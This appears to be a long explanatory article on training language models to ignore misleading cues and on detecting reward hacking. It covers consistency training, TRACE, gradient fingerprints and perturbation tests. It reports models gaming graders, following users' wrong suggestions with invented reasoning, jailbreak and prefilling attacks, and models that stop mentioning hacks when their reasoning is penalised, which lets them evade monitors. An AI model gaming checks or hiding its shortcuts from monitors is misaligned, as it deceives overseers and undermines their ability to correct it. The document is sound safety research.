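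The third check is a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to predict the cue from the corrected model's activations. The developer should train it from scratch after the correction, as Elazar and Goldberg's results showed. The prompts should contain random guesses, so that chance accuracy is 25%, because on the original prompts a probe could predict the guess 95% of the time from the correct answer alone.

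If the probe can still detect the cue, erasure has failed. This matters less for other corrections, because a model can represent a cue without using it, but later training could make the model use it again. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked a labelled direction during training, misaligned answers returned in the second epoch, which they attribute to the model finding new directions for the same trait. The developer should repeat the first two checks after any further fine-tuning.

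The next check covers cues that the correction did not target. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites a 2023 result by Li and colleagues that reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. For example, a model that no longer copies guesses might start to favour the longest option. The developer can run the same edits for other known cues before and after the correction, then repeat the search for unknown cues on the corrected model. Delzer and Bender considered one cue at a time, so their results don't show whether the corrections had this side effect.

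The developer should check task performance last, because it is easy to misread without the other results. On the original 1,000 prompts, a successful correction should lower the score from the copier's 95% to the reader's 80%, because the model no longer gains points by copying the guess. To find out whether the correction damaged the model's ability to answer questions, the developer should compare its accuracy before and after the correction on prompts that contain no guess and on unrelated tasks.

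## Training a model to reason the same way with and without a cue

A language model that follows a user's wrong guess often writes reasoning that supports the guessed answer and never mentions the guess. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) calls this *biased reasoning*. In one example, GPT-3.5 argued that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants and chose option A. When the prompt favoured option B, it argued that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients, and chose B.

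Either argument might convince someone who hadn't read the other. Comparing the two responses reveals the cue's influence, and consistency training uses the same comparison to correct the model.

### The biased reasoning rate

The *biased reasoning rate* measures how much more often a model chooses a particular wrong answer X when a cue points to it:

P(chooses X, with a cue for X) − P(chooses X, without the cue)

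Suppose a developer adds a wrong guess to each of 200 questions. The model chooses the guessed letter on 70 of them, and on 24 when the guess is absent. The guess therefore raises the rate of choosing that letter by 35% − 12% = 23 percentage points. Subtracting the 12% removes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

The result is a net figure, so it could combine 60 answers that the guess moved towards the guessed letter with 14 that it moved away. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore count the two kinds of switch separately in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*.

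The rate also depends only on answers, so it measures biased reasoning only if the model doesn't mention the cue. Chua and colleagues checked whether models mentioned the cue by reading 1,040 responses that agreed with one. GPT-3.5 mentioned a user's suggestion in 4% of the responses that agreed with it, and never mentioned most other kinds of cue.

### Using the model's own answers as targets

*Bias-augmented consistency training*, or BCT, has three steps:

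1. Ask the model each question without the cue, and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the prompt with the cue.

Because the choice in the second step is random, the cue is sometimes right. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid suggested answers instead of ignoring the suggestion.

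The developer has to supply a version of each prompt without the cue, but not the correct answers. This is the main difference from counterfactual data augmentation, which also inserts guesses but trains on the answer key. In the 1,000-question example, a model that scores 80% without guesses would produce 200 wrong targets, and BCT would teach it to repeat those mistakes. Its accuracy with guesses should approach 80% but not exceed it. Like counterfactual augmentation, BCT works even if the original guess is right on all 1,000 questions.

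The model needs to behave well without the cue. According to Gupta and colleagues, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

### Whether naming one cue protects against others

Chua and colleagues were the first to test whether consistency training on one named cue also protects a model against others. They trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 prompts in which a user suggested an answer, half of them with written reasoning. They added 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. A control model received the same kind of training without the suggestions.

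They then tested nine kinds of cue on tasks that were not in the training data. The table gives biased reasoning rates in percent, except for the "Are you sure?" cue and the order of responses, where it gives how often the model changed its choice.

| Cue | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| A user asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
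| The model's earlier turn contains a wrong answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| An example gives the same question a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| A black square marks the right answer in the examples but a wrong one in the question | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| In the examples, a bet's outcome always shows whether it was wise | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| An irrelevant fact mentions a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
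| Two responses appear in a different order | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training removed 86% of the effect of the named cue and 37% of the average effect of the other cues. That average fell by 16 points, and the control, further training on the model's own answers, accounts for 5 of them.

Varying the training cue helped. Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and put it in different places. With a single version, the average effect of the other cues fell by only 20%. They suspect that the model had trouble resisting flawed arguments because it copies their steps, whereas other cues bias it towards a particular answer.

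The training did not make the model more consistent in general. Chua and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each question and used entropy to measure how much the model's answers varied. Entropy is zero when all ten answers agree. It was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after training with either BCT or the control.

BCT also reduced *coherent* biased reasoning, in which the argument is internally consistent and supports the chosen answer, though its premises may be false. For instance, GPT-3.5 justified a wrong answer by claiming that a falling stock of capital goods can mean businesses are investing in better technology. Coherent biased reasoning made up 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to MMLU questions before training and 15.1% afterwards. The reduction is useful because a grader who checks each step for logical errors could miss these cases, and may not know enough to reject the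 premises.

On prompts without cues, accuracy fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control scored 61.1%. But on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. This is early evidence that training a model to ignore users' suggestions can make it ignore text it needs.

### When no prompt lacks the cue

BCT barely reduced the influence of response order, and it could not have targeted that influence directly. A developer can delete a user's suggestion from a prompt, but two responses must appear in some order. If a model prefers whichever response comes first, its choice is biased in both orders, so neither choice is a suitable training target for the opposite order.

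*Rate matching*, introduced by Imran and colleagues, can avoid this problem. It compares how often the model makes a choice under different versions of a prompt, none of which has to be free of the cue. Suppose a model prefers response A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. A developer could train both rates towards their average of 60%. The order would then stop affecting the choice, and the developer would not have to judge which response is better. Imran and colleagues did not try this, since all their experiments used a prompt without the cue as the reference.

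### Matching activations as well as answers

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared BCT with a method that works on the model's internal activations. The researchers first copied activations from a prompt without a suggestion into the model while it processed the same prompt with a suggestion added. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying activations at only one layer raised the rate to 65%.

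*Activation consistency training*, or ACT, teaches the model to produce similar activations by itself. It minimises the average, over layers l and tokens t, of

‖h(l, t, with cue) − h₀(l, t, without cue)‖²

where h is an activation in the model during training and h₀ is the matching activation in the original model. The average covers only the run of tokens at the end that both prompts share. If a user writes "I like answer A" before a question, that run is the question and everything after it. ACT does not train on responses at all.

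The table gives percentages for the original model, ACT and BCT, in that order. The first measure is how often the model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user. The second is how often jailbreaks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Avoids the suggested answer | Jailbreak succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 64.0 / 61.7 | 54.4 / 16.9 / 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 82.4 / 80.0 | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5 |
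| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 73.3 / 74.0 | 88.8 / 72.4 / 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 80.1 / 79.5 | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 86.7 / 89.2 | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9 |

The two methods did about equally well against suggestions, but BCT was much better against jailbreaks. BCT also made Gemini 2.5 Flash answer fewer harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. The model answered 98.1% of them before training, 95.2% after ACT and 73.1% after BCT. Neither method lowered accuracy on MMLU by more than 2.5 points.

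The target responses need to come from the current model. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on old responses from GPT-3.5, Gemini's MMLU accuracy dropped from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before.

The suggestion tests used new questions but the same kind of cue as in training, so they do not show whether either method protects against unlisted cues.

### Four methods on five models

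Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two methods that match other parts of the computation. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. *Attention consistency training* (AttCT) matches how much each token draws on the others, and *MLP consistency training* (MLPCT) matches activations inside the MLP.

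They trained five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on 4,000 prompts containing suggestions. The table gives averages over the five models. The middle columns show the biased reasoning rate after training as a percentage of the original rate. The last column shows how often the models agreed with users on a separate Anthropic test of sycophancy, where 50% means no sycophancy.

| Method | Rate left, held-out test (%) | Rate left, MMLU (%) | Agreement on the Anthropic test (%) |
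|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| BCT | 78 | 95 | 78 |
| ACT | 4 | 3 | 80 |
| MLPCT | 19 | 10 | 84 |
| AttCT | 2 | 9 | 84 |

The three internal methods almost eliminated the effect of a suggestion on multiple-choice answers, but the models still agreed with users far too often on the Anthropic test. BCT had a lower average on that test mainly because Gemma 3 27B dropped from 92% to 46%. The other four models fell by one to five points. So near-perfect results on one sycophancy test are poor evidence of how a model will do on another.

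BCT's weak results in the middle columns may be partly due to learning rates (which set the size of each training step) that were too low to change the model much. Gupta and colleagues reused this code for their own comparison and chose learning rates 10 and 100 times those in the code's BCT configurations.

Capability costs were low. MMLU accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method.

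The internal methods, ACT and AttCT, failed against prefilling attacks, which put misleading text after the prompt, at the start of the model's answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on the prompt are identical with and without the attack, and these methods have nothing to correct. ACT lowered the attack's effect only from 52% to 50% on Llama-3.1-8B, and raised it from 36% to 80% on Gemma 3 27B. A version of BCT that also trained on refusals reduced the effect to zero on both models.

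### How far protection extends on recent models

Gupta and colleagues trained models with BCT, ACT, AttCT and rate matching on the same 1,213 questions with suggested answers. They tested the models on suggested answers and five other kinds of cue, similar to those of Chua and colleagues. The table shows how often, in percent, a wrong cue changed a correct answer to the cued one.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: suggestion | Gemma-2-2B: five other cues | Llama-3.1-8B: suggestion | Llama-3.1-8B: five other cues |
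|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| Rate matching | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

Every method worked much better on the cue used in its training than on other cues. BCT gave Llama no protection against the other cues on average, but its effect varied by cue. The rate at which Llama followed a wrong answer planted in its earlier turn fell from 75.1% to 58.0%, while the rate at which it followed a misleading argument rose from 50.9% to 74.3%.

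Rate matching transferred best, though part of its lead on Gemma came from a habit of answering D, which makes a model less likely to follow cues for other letters. The method samples many responses to each question with and without the cue. Let p be the share of responses with the cue that choose the cued answer, and p₀ the same share without the cue. Each response to the cued prompt earns the reward

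−(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the response chooses the cued answer and 0 otherwise. If p is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.05, following the cue earns −0.21 and not following it earns 0.14. The reward shrinks to zero as the two shares become equal. It does not depend on the written reasoning, whereas BCT also trains the model to leave the cue out of its reasoning.

The models in this comparison answered with only a letter, but Imran and colleagues tested BCT and rate matching on models that reason before answering. They trained the models on misleading arguments and tested them with five other cues on very hard questions. Both methods reduced switches to the wrong answer by similar amounts on Llama-3.1-8B. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rate matching reduced these switches but BCT did not, mainly because BCT made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer planted in its earlier turn.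 Rate matching needed 64 training questions, compared with at least 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 256 responses to each question.

These results suggest that the 37% reduction on GPT-3.5 is a poor guide to newer models. Training on one cue often gives some protection against others, but how much depends on the method, the model and the cue, and sometimes the model relies more on another cue after training. The experiments on unlisted cues also used models far smaller than today's best. A developer should therefore test for protection against unlisted cues rather than count on it.

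Moving the same cue to another part of the prompt can make the training much less effective. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question. When the test cue was also there, each method removed at least 80% of its effect. When it came after the answer options, ACT and AttCT removed only 14% to 28%. Training with cues in four positions made BCT work for cues at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the beginning.

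Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, attribute some of BCT's problems to its fixed set of target responses. In their method, the model writes a new response to the cued prompt at each training step. A frozen copy of the original model then computes the probability of each token in that response given the prompt without the cue, and training discourages tokens that are more likely with the cue than without it. If a token's probability is 0.8 with the cue and 0.2 without it, the penalty is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

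Across three reasoning models, this training reduced the rate of choosing a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. It also largely avoided the losses of ability that BCT sometimes caused, including a 28-point drop on a mathematics test. But the cue was again a user's suggestion, so these results show an improvement only in training on a cue known in advance.

### When the user is right

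A model that ignores everything users suggest gets a perfect score on tests that use only wrong cues. Gupta and colleagues also tested correct suggestions, and found that training reduced their influence about as much as that of wrong ones. They took questions the model got wrong without help and added either the correct answer or a different wrong answer as a suggestion. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the two drops differed by no more than seven percentage points on average for any method and model.

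Whether this is a fault depends on how much the user knows. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60%, B 20%, and C and D 10% each. A user suggests B. If such users are right 70% of the time and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other three options, they are seven times as likely to suggest B when it is correct as when any particular other option is. The probability of B rises to

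(0.2 × 7)/(0.6 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 64%

and the model should change its answer. If users are right only 40% of the time, the factor is 2, B reaches 33%, and the model should stay with A.

In Gupta and colleagues' training data, the suggestion was right only about 20% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random among four options. Ignoring it made sense there, but it is a problem if the model also ignores suggestions from users who know more than it does.

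Gupta and colleagues tried to avoid this by changing BCT's targets. One version shifted the saved answers towards the suggestion, as if the suggestion had a fixed chance of being right. Another used the answer key to keep correct targets and to replace wrong ones when the suggestion was correct. Neither made the model selective about which suggestions it followed. Both mostly weakened the training, so correct and wrong suggestions both kept more influence.

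Rewarding correct answers directly is a more promising approach. *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, a 2026 experiment cited by Gupta and colleagues, used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time. The trained models kept their performance when the cue was right. But this approach requires an answer key, and consistency training was meant to avoid needing one.

The developer also has to distinguish a user's opinion from new information. A doctor who asks for an independent second opinion may want the model to ignore the diagnosis she suggests. But if she adds that a blood test came back negative, deleting the result would remove evidence the model needs, so its answer to the shortened prompt would be the wrong training target.

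## Detecting reasoning shortcuts that nobody has listed

When a model finds an answer by trying numbers until one fits, the prompt contains no cue that consistency training could target. A developer has to look for this kind of shortcut in how the model reaches its answers.

### Judging solutions against written criteria

The most direct approach is to describe the unacceptable strategies and have a language model check solutions against the description. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, did this for problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call a solution hacked if it reaches the right answer by replacing an essential step with a shortcut. Their criteria come down to three questions:

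- Does the shortcut replace the step that the problem is meant to test?
- Does it avoid the intended ability, or is it another legitimate way of using it?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

For example, one task was to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. A model took the sixth root of the product, about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found six consecutive primes that matched. The steps were sound, but the model never used the number theory that the problem was meant to test. Checking each step for mistakes is therefore a poor substitute for these criteria. When Ren and colleagues tried it on solutions with correct answers, it passed 15% of the hacked solutions and flagged 53% of the honest ones.

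Their own judge is a vote among three language models, none of which votes on its own solutions. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. Some of this rise occurs because the weaker models attempted only the harder problems. For the strongest version in each model family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. Across the two harder sets, the judge classified between 8.2% (Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of a model's correct answers as hacked.

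To check the judge, experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions. The judge missed 39% of the hacks they found and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms in this sample, but they had chosen the sample to contain many hacks. Among 1,000 solutions with 100 hacks, the same error rates would give 61 correct flags and about 150 false ones. A separate correction, made for an earlier version of the judge, raised the estimates for three strong models in every subject. The rates for hard problems may therefore be too low, but they aren't necessarily lower bounds for every model and subject.

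The same criteria can discourage hacking. Ren and colleagues told three models to plan a derivation before solving each problem, mark key steps as derived or guessed, and abstain if they could not solve the problem rigorously. The share of hacked solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and honestly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from losing correct answers that had relied on shortcuts.

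### When researchers plant the shortcut

It is easier to establish that a model took a shortcut when researchers have planted it. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave coding agents tables of data and asked them to build a model with the best possible score on a public test. A hidden test used data without the shortcut. They built three kinds of task:

- **Shared sources.** Records from the same user or device appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up that source's past values.
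- **Near-copies.** Each public test record has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answer.
- **No signal.** The labels are random, so an agent can beat 50% consistently only by fitting the public test's labels.

Judges classified 57.1% of the runs by seven agents as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for shared sources, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% for random labels. Warning the agents against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

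The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but they had been told which three shortcuts were planted and could see the hidden test scores. BaitBench therefore measures how often agents take a known shortcut, but does not show whether a judge would notice one that nobody had described.

### Measuring how early the answer is available

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* introduced TRACE, a method that needs no description of the shortcut. It assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less work than doing the task. A model that copies a leaked answer can give that answer before it has written most of its reasoning, however long and plausible the full text is. TRACE measures this in four steps:

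1. Cut the chain of thought at several points.
2. At each point, make the model answer immediately. For mathematics, sample five answers and average their rewards.
3. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.
4. Flag the response if the area is larger than the model's average before reinforcement learning.

The table shows four invented cases. We calculate the area by joining neighbouring points with straight lines. For the first row, the area is 0.25 × (0/2 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 1/2) = 0.275.

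| How the model gets the answer | 0% kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derives it | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |
| Copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Knows it at once, because the question is easy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Tries numbers until one fits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |

With a threshold of 0.4, TRACE would correctly pass the derivation and flag the copied answer. But it would wrongly flag the easy question and miss the search, because the assumption about effort fails in both cases. An easy question needs no written reasoning, and a search like the one for six primes can take as long as a derivation.

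The researchers tested TRACE on models they had trained with planted loopholes. In mathematics, either the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, or the grader accepted any negative number. In coding, either the prompt contained a solution, or the grader accepted any program with the word "else" in it. They compared TRACE with *monitors*, language models that read the reasoning and judge whether it is genuine. They scored each method by F1, which is high only if the method catches most hacks and most of its flags are right.

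TRACE outperformed a 72-billion-parameter monitor by more than 65% in mathematics and a 32-billion-parameter monitor by more than 30% in coding. Reading the text can fail to reveal the negative-number loophole, because some models solved the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. When TRACE forced these models to answer early, their answers were already negative.

Multiple-choice questions are a difficult case. In the 1,000-question example, a model that copies the guess earns an average reward of 0.95 at every cut, so its area is 0.95. A model that reads the question earns about 0.80 at every cut if it can choose its answer without writing anything, so its area is about 0.80. Both areas could exceed the threshold. The researchers did find that models trained on multiple-choice questions relied less on their written reasoning.

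They also made the leaked answer harder to use by replacing it with a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12. Models took longer to learn this loophole but eventually exploited it almost fully. The large monitor caught these hacks more easily than direct copying, because the models had to write out the calculation. So a monitor may help with some elaborate hacks that would be harder to detect with TRACE.

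The threshold is another weak point because it assumes that the model did not hack before reinforcement learning. Many assistants already follow users' guesses, so their starting scores would be high and TRACE could miss further copying.

### Whether TRACE finds unlisted loopholes

The researchers also used TRACE to look for a loophole. They trained a model on mathematics problems, about a quarter of which contained the leaked answer, and sorted its responses into two clusters by their TRACE scores. A language model then compared the clusters and correctly identified the problem number as the loophole. It failed to do so when they formed the clusters from a monitor's verdicts instead.

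However, the prompt for the comparison already included the information that hacking cases "typically have hints at the beginning". The experiment therefore does not show that the method can recover a loophole nobody has described, but it does show that TRACE scores can separate the affected questions from the rest, which would help an investigator.

### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* looks at how a model's weights would have to change to make a response more likely. The idea is that copying an answer and deriving it would require different changes, even if the written reasoning looks similar. The method works as follows:

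1. Choose the five layers that change the activations most.
2. Add a small set of trainable weights to these layers, as in LoRA, and compute the gradient of the model's loss on the response.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers and rescale it to length 1. This is the response's *fingerprint*.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
5. Have a person or a strong language model read the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decide which cluster contains the hacks.

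Each response then gets a score between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−d_h)/(exp(−d_h) + exp(−d_c))

Here d_h and d_c are the squared distances from the response's fingerprint to the centres of the hacking and clean clusters. If d_h is 0.2 and d_c is 1.0, the score is 0.82/(0.82 + 0.37) = 0.69, so the response probably belongs in the hacking cluster.

On coding problems with a leaked solution, this method reached an F1 of about 80%, compared with 60% for TRACE and 10% for a monitor. On multiple-choice logic puzzles, it also reached about 80%, compared with 60% for TRACE and 40% for the monitor. The puzzles contained no leak, so the models hacked them by guessing or by choosing the right option after faulty reasoning. GPT-5 provided the correct labels for the puzzles by reading the reasoning, so the puzzle result depends on its judgement.

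The method relies on hacking being the main difference between the two clusters. If the training data mixed algebra and geometry, the clusters might separate the subjects instead. The method also works less well when more than 90% of the responses are hacks, because the clustering tends to produce groups closer in size. If every response copied a leaked answer, the two clusters would reflect some other difference.

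Reading a few examples can also give a false impression of a cluster. On the coding problems, GPT-5.3 judged 94% to 100% of the sampled responses from the cleaner cluster to be honest. A test that replaced the leaked solution with a wrong one put the share of honest responses at only 55% to 59%. GPT-5.3 still correctly identified which cluster was cleaner, although many of the responses in that cluster were hacked.

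### Turning detection into suppression

The same study used fingerprints to choose training data. The researchers stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant and had the model answer the training questions again. They discarded responses that were incorrect or looked hacked, then fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table shows accuracy in percent. For mathematics and code, a question counts as solved only if the model gets it right both with a correct leak and with an incorrect one.

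| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data without the loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |
| Data with the loophole | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| The same, stopped early | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Then fine-tuned on random correct responses | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Then fine-tuned on responses chosen by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Then fine-tuned on responses chosen by fingerprints | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |

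Fingerprints gave the best result on all three tasks. In mathematics, though, stopping early accounts for about 25 of the 31 points gained over uncorrected training, and a developer needs some measure of hacking to know when to stop. Fingerprints also beat TRACE by only about nine of 440 questions in mathematics and seven of 230 puzzles. The evidence is strongest for code, where fine-tuning on random responses or on TRACE's selection left the model worse than stopping early alone.

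### Measuring early commitment

TRACE has to sample several early answers at each point and needs a grader to score them. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both requirements by measuring the model's confidence in its answer. After each reasoning step, the method inserts the marker that normally introduces the final answer and records the probabilities the model gives to the next token.

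They compute the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favours one token. If A, B, C and D are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If A has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. If the entropy is low from the start, the model has probably settled on an answer before reasoning about it. As with TRACE, the final score is the area under a curve, which here plots the model's certainty over the course of its reasoning.

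Zhang and colleagues found this method about 15 times faster than TRACE. It was about as accurate as TRACE in mathematics, and its F1 on code was 7.1% higher on average. But they chose each method's threshold by maximising F1 on a validation set, which requires labelled examples of the shortcut.

One of Zhang and colleagues' settings closely resembles a user's guess. The prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular value, and that value was correct. They counted a response as a shortcut if the model got the question wrong without this hint. They then measured how often a random shortcut response scored higher than a random honest one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Across three small models, it happened 78% to 83% of the time in mathematics, but only 64% to 71% on code. The method therefore detects some reliance on a suggestion, but on code it would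 often confuse the two kinds of response.

Early certainty is also a sign of an easy question, so this method has the same false alarms as TRACE. It can also miss a slow search, because the model remains uncertain until the search succeeds. The method checks only the first token of the answer, so it can't distinguish a model that knows the whole answer from one that might be sure only that a program's output begins with a bracket.

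Zhang and colleagues also used the flags to correct reward models, which often accepted shortcut responses with convincing explanations. They added a warning to each flagged response, saying that the response probably did not reflect how the model had made its decision. The reward models then accepted a larger share of honest responses. A plain warning worked better than a numerical probability.

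### Changing something that should not matter

A developer can also test the answer itself. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains and has to write a rule that explains which ones go east. A good rule might be "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead wrote a list, such as "train0 goes east, train1 goes west". An ordinary grader that checks the rule only on the trains in the puzzle accepts both answers.

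Their method, *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing*, checks each rule twice. The first check uses the original puzzle, and the second uses a copy in which every train and car has a new name (train0 might become t1) but the same colours and other properties. The rule about red cars passes both checks, but the list fails the second because train0 no longer exists. A rule that passes only the first check counts as a shortcut.

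Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 produced four shortcuts and the much smaller GPT-5 nano produced 368. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high, so more reasoning did not prevent the problem. Some models wrote the list in the form of a rule, for example that a train goes east if it contains one of several named cars.

GPT-4o and the other models trained without reinforcement learning with automatic graders took no shortcuts. Some models trained with it, including the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, also took none, but Olmo 3's successor, Olmo 3.1, which had more of this training, produced 13. Nobody had planted these shortcuts, so this result is stronger evidence of discovery than the experiments with leaked answers.

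The second check can also replace the original grader. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with each check as its grader. With the ordinary check, the model's scores on the two checks began to diverge after about 250 training steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. With the second check, which renames the trains, the gap stayed near zero. This method therefore suppresses the shortcut without anyone having to label responses or choose a threshold.

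The developer still has to find a change that preserves the correct answer and breaks the shortcut. Renaming would not expose a rule that used "or" to join the full descriptions of all the eastbound trains, such as "has a short red car and a long blue car". Such a rule could pass both checks, leaving a gap of zero between them, and still be useless for classifying a new train. A developer should therefore also test the rules on new trains.

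Other tasks also allow *isomorphic* changes. *LGMT* (2026) renames the objects and properties in logical arguments, which should not affect whether the conclusion follows. In the 1,000-question example, a developer could shuffle the answer options and update the user's guess to match. But a model that copies the guess would pass this test because it would still choose the same option. To expose the copying, the developer would have to change only the guess, which requires suspecting that the guess matters.

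### Deciding what a flag means

A high TRACE score or an unusual fingerprint does not identify the strategy the model used, so someone has to read the flagged responses, work out which strategy they share, and decide whether it is unwanted.

Even with written categories, it is hard to identify which strategy a solution used. Ren and colleagues looked at 67 solutions that both an expert and an early version of their judge considered hacked. The expert and the judge chose the same category, such as guessing a formula or extending a pattern, for only 48% of them.

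The same technique, such as testing a candidate answer, can also be legitimate in one solution and a shortcut in another. In one of their chemistry examples, a model used the data to derive an equation for an unknown metal, tried iron, and ruled out the alternatives, which showed that the metal had to be iron. In another, a model recalled thallium sulfate and checked that its metal content matched, but it didn't consider other thallium salts, so it hadn't shown that the answer had to be thallium sulfate.

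As with the birds and their backgrounds, whether a cue is unwanted depends partly on the model's purpose. Looking up a user's past values fails on BaitBench's hidden test, where all the users are new, but it would suit a company that wants predictions about its existing customers.

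## What happens when written reasoning is penalised

Once developers can recognise a shortcut in a model's chain of thought, the most direct way to suppress it is to penalise it during reinforcement learning. A monitor checks each response, including the reasoning, and any response that shows the shortcut loses reward. Because the monitor sees only text, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

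### Using a shortcut and mentioning it

Suppose the monitor in the 1,000-question example flags reasoning that refers to the user's guess. It would catch "the user thinks it's B, so B is probably right", but it would probably pass an invented argument for B, even if the guess led the model to B. Some models hardly mention such cues even before any penalty, as Chua and colleagues found with GPT-3.5.

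Developers therefore need to measure how often the model uses the shortcut, which they can estimate by changing the guess and seeing whether the answer changes. They also need to measure how often the reasoning mentions the shortcut when the model has used it. They want the first rate to fall and the second to stay high, because a hack is easiest to catch when the reasoning openly mentions it. Penalising the reasoning lowers both rates. Adversarial erasure has a similar weakness, since Elazar and Goldberg's adversary stopped detecting the cue while a new classifier still could.

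### A training run at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) measured both effects in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that the run had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. During training, hacking-related wording became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

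Anyone judging by the wording alone would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. But if the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the solution characteristics did, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled and mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%. The wording was therefore a poor guide even to the hacks that the model still mentioned.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The penalty may not have caused the rise in hacking, because reinforcement learning can produce that by itself. Google analysed an existing run rather than designing an experiment, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

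One reason they might not is that models differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Cheng (2026) points out that Gemini models do better than OpenAI's models on a test of this ability. A model with less control might find it harder to stop mentioning its hacks while still using them.

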